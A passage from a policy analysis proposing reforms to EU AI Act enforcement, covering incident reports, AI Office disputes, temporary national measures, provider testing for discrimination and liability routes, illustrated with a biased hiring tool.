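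An even simpler reform would be to also send incident reports to the country where the harm occurred. Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to pass them only to the provider's home country, and lawmakers could amend it to add the country of harm. The AI Office might then have to send reports about a flaw in a popular chatbot to all 27 countries, but a shared record would let each authority look up the incidents that concern it.

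Equality and data protection bodies also need a way to get information from other countries. The EDPB and EDPS recommended a more specific procedure for exchanging it and pointed to the GDPR's rules on mutual assistance, which normally require an answer within a month. The final law requires authorities to provide documents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline.

### Settling disputes with the AI Office

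More information will not help if the AI Office sees the Spanish evidence and still declines to investigate the American model. Under the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board can settle disagreements between authorities with a binding decision. Lawmakers could give the AI Board a similar role.

But this would let national governments' representatives overrule the Commission, and a full procedure could take months, as it did in the WhatsApp case. It would be safer to let the AI Board review only the AI Office's refusals to investigate. The Board could have two months to decide whether the Office must open an investigation, while the Office and the EU courts would still decide whether the American company had broken the law.

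This would make it harder for the AI Office to ignore a well-supported request. It would not protect applicants during the investigation.

### Temporary national measures

When the AI Office is the only supervisor of a hiring tool, the Spanish authority cannot suspend it, even if the evidence is strong. Lawmakers could let national authorities order temporary measures in urgent cases, as the GDPR does. This would address the EDPB and EDPS's concern about the AI Office failing to act, though they did not propose this remedy.

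The GDPR's three-month limit would be too short, because a Spanish order could expire before the end of the four months the AI Office has to answer a request. A better rule would keep the order in force until the Office had replied and, if it opened a case, decided whether to impose its own measures. The authority issuing the order would have to show evidence of serious harm, and the company could challenge the order in court.

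Companies could object that 27 authorities might restrict one product in 27 different ways, which exclusive supervision was meant to prevent. But the Act already accepts this risk for the Portuguese firm's tool, which each country can restrict in its own market. The AI Office could also have the power to lift an unjustified order. Experience in Hamburg and Norway suggests that temporary measures can push a slow authority to act, though they work best when an earlier decision has established the breach.

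### Information about models in any product

Article 75(3) lets a national authority ask the AI Office about a model only while investigating a high-risk system. If lawmakers removed that condition, an authority could also ask about the model used in an image app that produces fake nudes or in a town's tool for ranking market stallholders. The EDPB and EDPS pointed out that no list of high-risk systems can include every system that poses a substantial risk to people's rights.

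The AI Office might receive far more requests as a result, and model providers would worry about their trade secrets. Lawmakers could limit the right to cases where the authority has evidence of a breach or serious harm, and the existing confidentiality rules would still apply.

The two examples also show that information helps an authority enforce the Act only if the Act imposes a relevant duty. The authority could use the information about the image app to enforce the ban on such apps, which took effect on 2 December 2026. In the case of the town's tool, it might learn that the model caused the unfair ranking and still find that no one had broken a rule in the Act.

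### A duty to look for the flaw

Lawmakers could close that last gap by requiring model providers to test for unlawful discrimination and reduce what they find. Williams and colleagues expect policymakers will need to regulate the original developers to control the risks from modified models, and think rules for some firms that modify models may also be justified. They focus mainly on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but their reasoning about who can control a risk also applies to the hiring tool.

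A general duty to make a model fair in all uses would be unworkable, because the original developer cannot foresee every change its customers might make. Lawmakers could instead require the developer to test the model for the high-risk uses its licence allows. If the American company permits hiring tools, it would have to run a standard set of job applications through the model and tell the Portuguese firm the results.

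The firm would still have to test its own version. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the techniques for improving a finished model raised its test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the computation of the original training. A firm can therefore change a model substantially while staying far below the one-third threshold at which the Commission would treat the firm as a model provider.

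Testing by the company may also need outside checks. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a mathematical model of an AI vendor that controls part of the evidence about its product. The vendor's best choice is to meet the visible requirements and then reduce harm only as far as the expected penalties justify. Unless it eliminates the harm altogether, its effort is:

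effort = (penalty scale / cost of reducing harm) × (exposure from vendor and customer evidence + exposure from independent audits)

A customer that cannot easily change suppliers has less reason to monitor the product, which reduces the first kind of exposure. In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 37 per cent when customers are locked in and there are no independent audits, to 27 per cent when customers can switch more easily, and to zero when there are also strong audits.

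Burnat and Davidson chose these inputs for illustration, so the percentages are not forecasts. The mechanism is still plausible for the hiring tool, because the Portuguese firm depends on its supplier and cannot inspect the training data. A clear right to test models for discrimination would let the AI Office gather evidence that the American company does not control.

### Claims for compensation

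People harmed by AI can also sue without waiting for an authority to act. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and lets people claim against the makers of defective components. The directive does not mention general-purpose models by name, but a model built into a product should normally count as a component, even if customers access it only over the internet.

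If a flaw in a model causes a diagnostic device to miss a tumour, the patient could sue the device's manufacturer, the model's developer or both, without having to prove that either was careless. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full compensation from either. The developer can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the device's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

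The patient must still prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in two ways:

- If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
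- If the case is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely. The company can rebut the presumption.

These rules do little for the rejected job applicants. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss do not create liability on their own. An applicant rejected because of a career break would normally have no claim under the directive against either the Portuguese firm or the American company.

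The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have come closer to closing these gaps. It was meant to help people bring fault-based claims under national law, and the Commission gave discrimination by AI in recruitment as an example. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If an applicant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's harmful output.

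The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. The proposal would have given applicants common rules on evidence, but they would still have had to prove fault. If the American company had no duty to look for the bias, its failure to do so might not have counted as fault.

For now, the applicants' best claim is probably against the Spanish employer. Under EU equality law, if an applicant establishes facts that suggest sex discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. But the applicant may not know that software produced the ranking, and has no general right to see how other candidates scored. An employer that pays compensation could try to recover the money from the Portuguese firm, which could then seek it from the American company, but their contracts may limit such claims.

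Burnat and Davidson find that liability for harmful outcomes gives a vendor a reason to reduce harm even when regulators have little evidence. This works well when the harm is visible, as with a missed tumour. But a rejected applicant sees only the rejection, not whether it was wrongful, so liability cannot replace incident reports and tests by authorities.

### What can happen without new legislation

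The AI Office and national authorities could make several of these changes themselves. The AI Office could promise to answer requests for action against model providers within four months, as it must already do for the systems it supervises. It could also ask for the model's name in its incident reporting form. Both steps would take few resources, though neither would bind a future AI Office or force a company to fill in every field.

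| Remedy | Main gap it addresses | Possible now | Needs legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More systems under the AI Office | No competent authority | No | New rules on competence or a power to take over cases |
| Independent agency | No action | No | A law creating the agency |
| Joint teams | No information | Voluntary teams and shared tests | A duty to take part |
| Shared incident record | No information | A field for the model's name | A duty to name it |
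| Notice to the country of harm | No information | Voluntary notices from the AI Office | A duty to send them |
| Settling disputes | No action | A voluntary deadline for replies | Binding decisions |
| Temporary national measures | No action | No | New national powers |
| Information about models in any product | No information | Voluntary answers from the AI Office | A right to an answer |
| Testing models for discrimination | No duty | Voluntary commitments by providers | A duty to test and repair |
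| Compensation for discrimination | No action by authorities | Claims under equality and data protection law | Common rules on evidence |

The Commission could consider the remaining proposals when it evaluates whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, which the AI Act requires it to do by 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules for hiring tools will have applied for only eight months by then, so the evaluation will have few cases to draw on unless authorities start recording beforehand which models are involved in failures.
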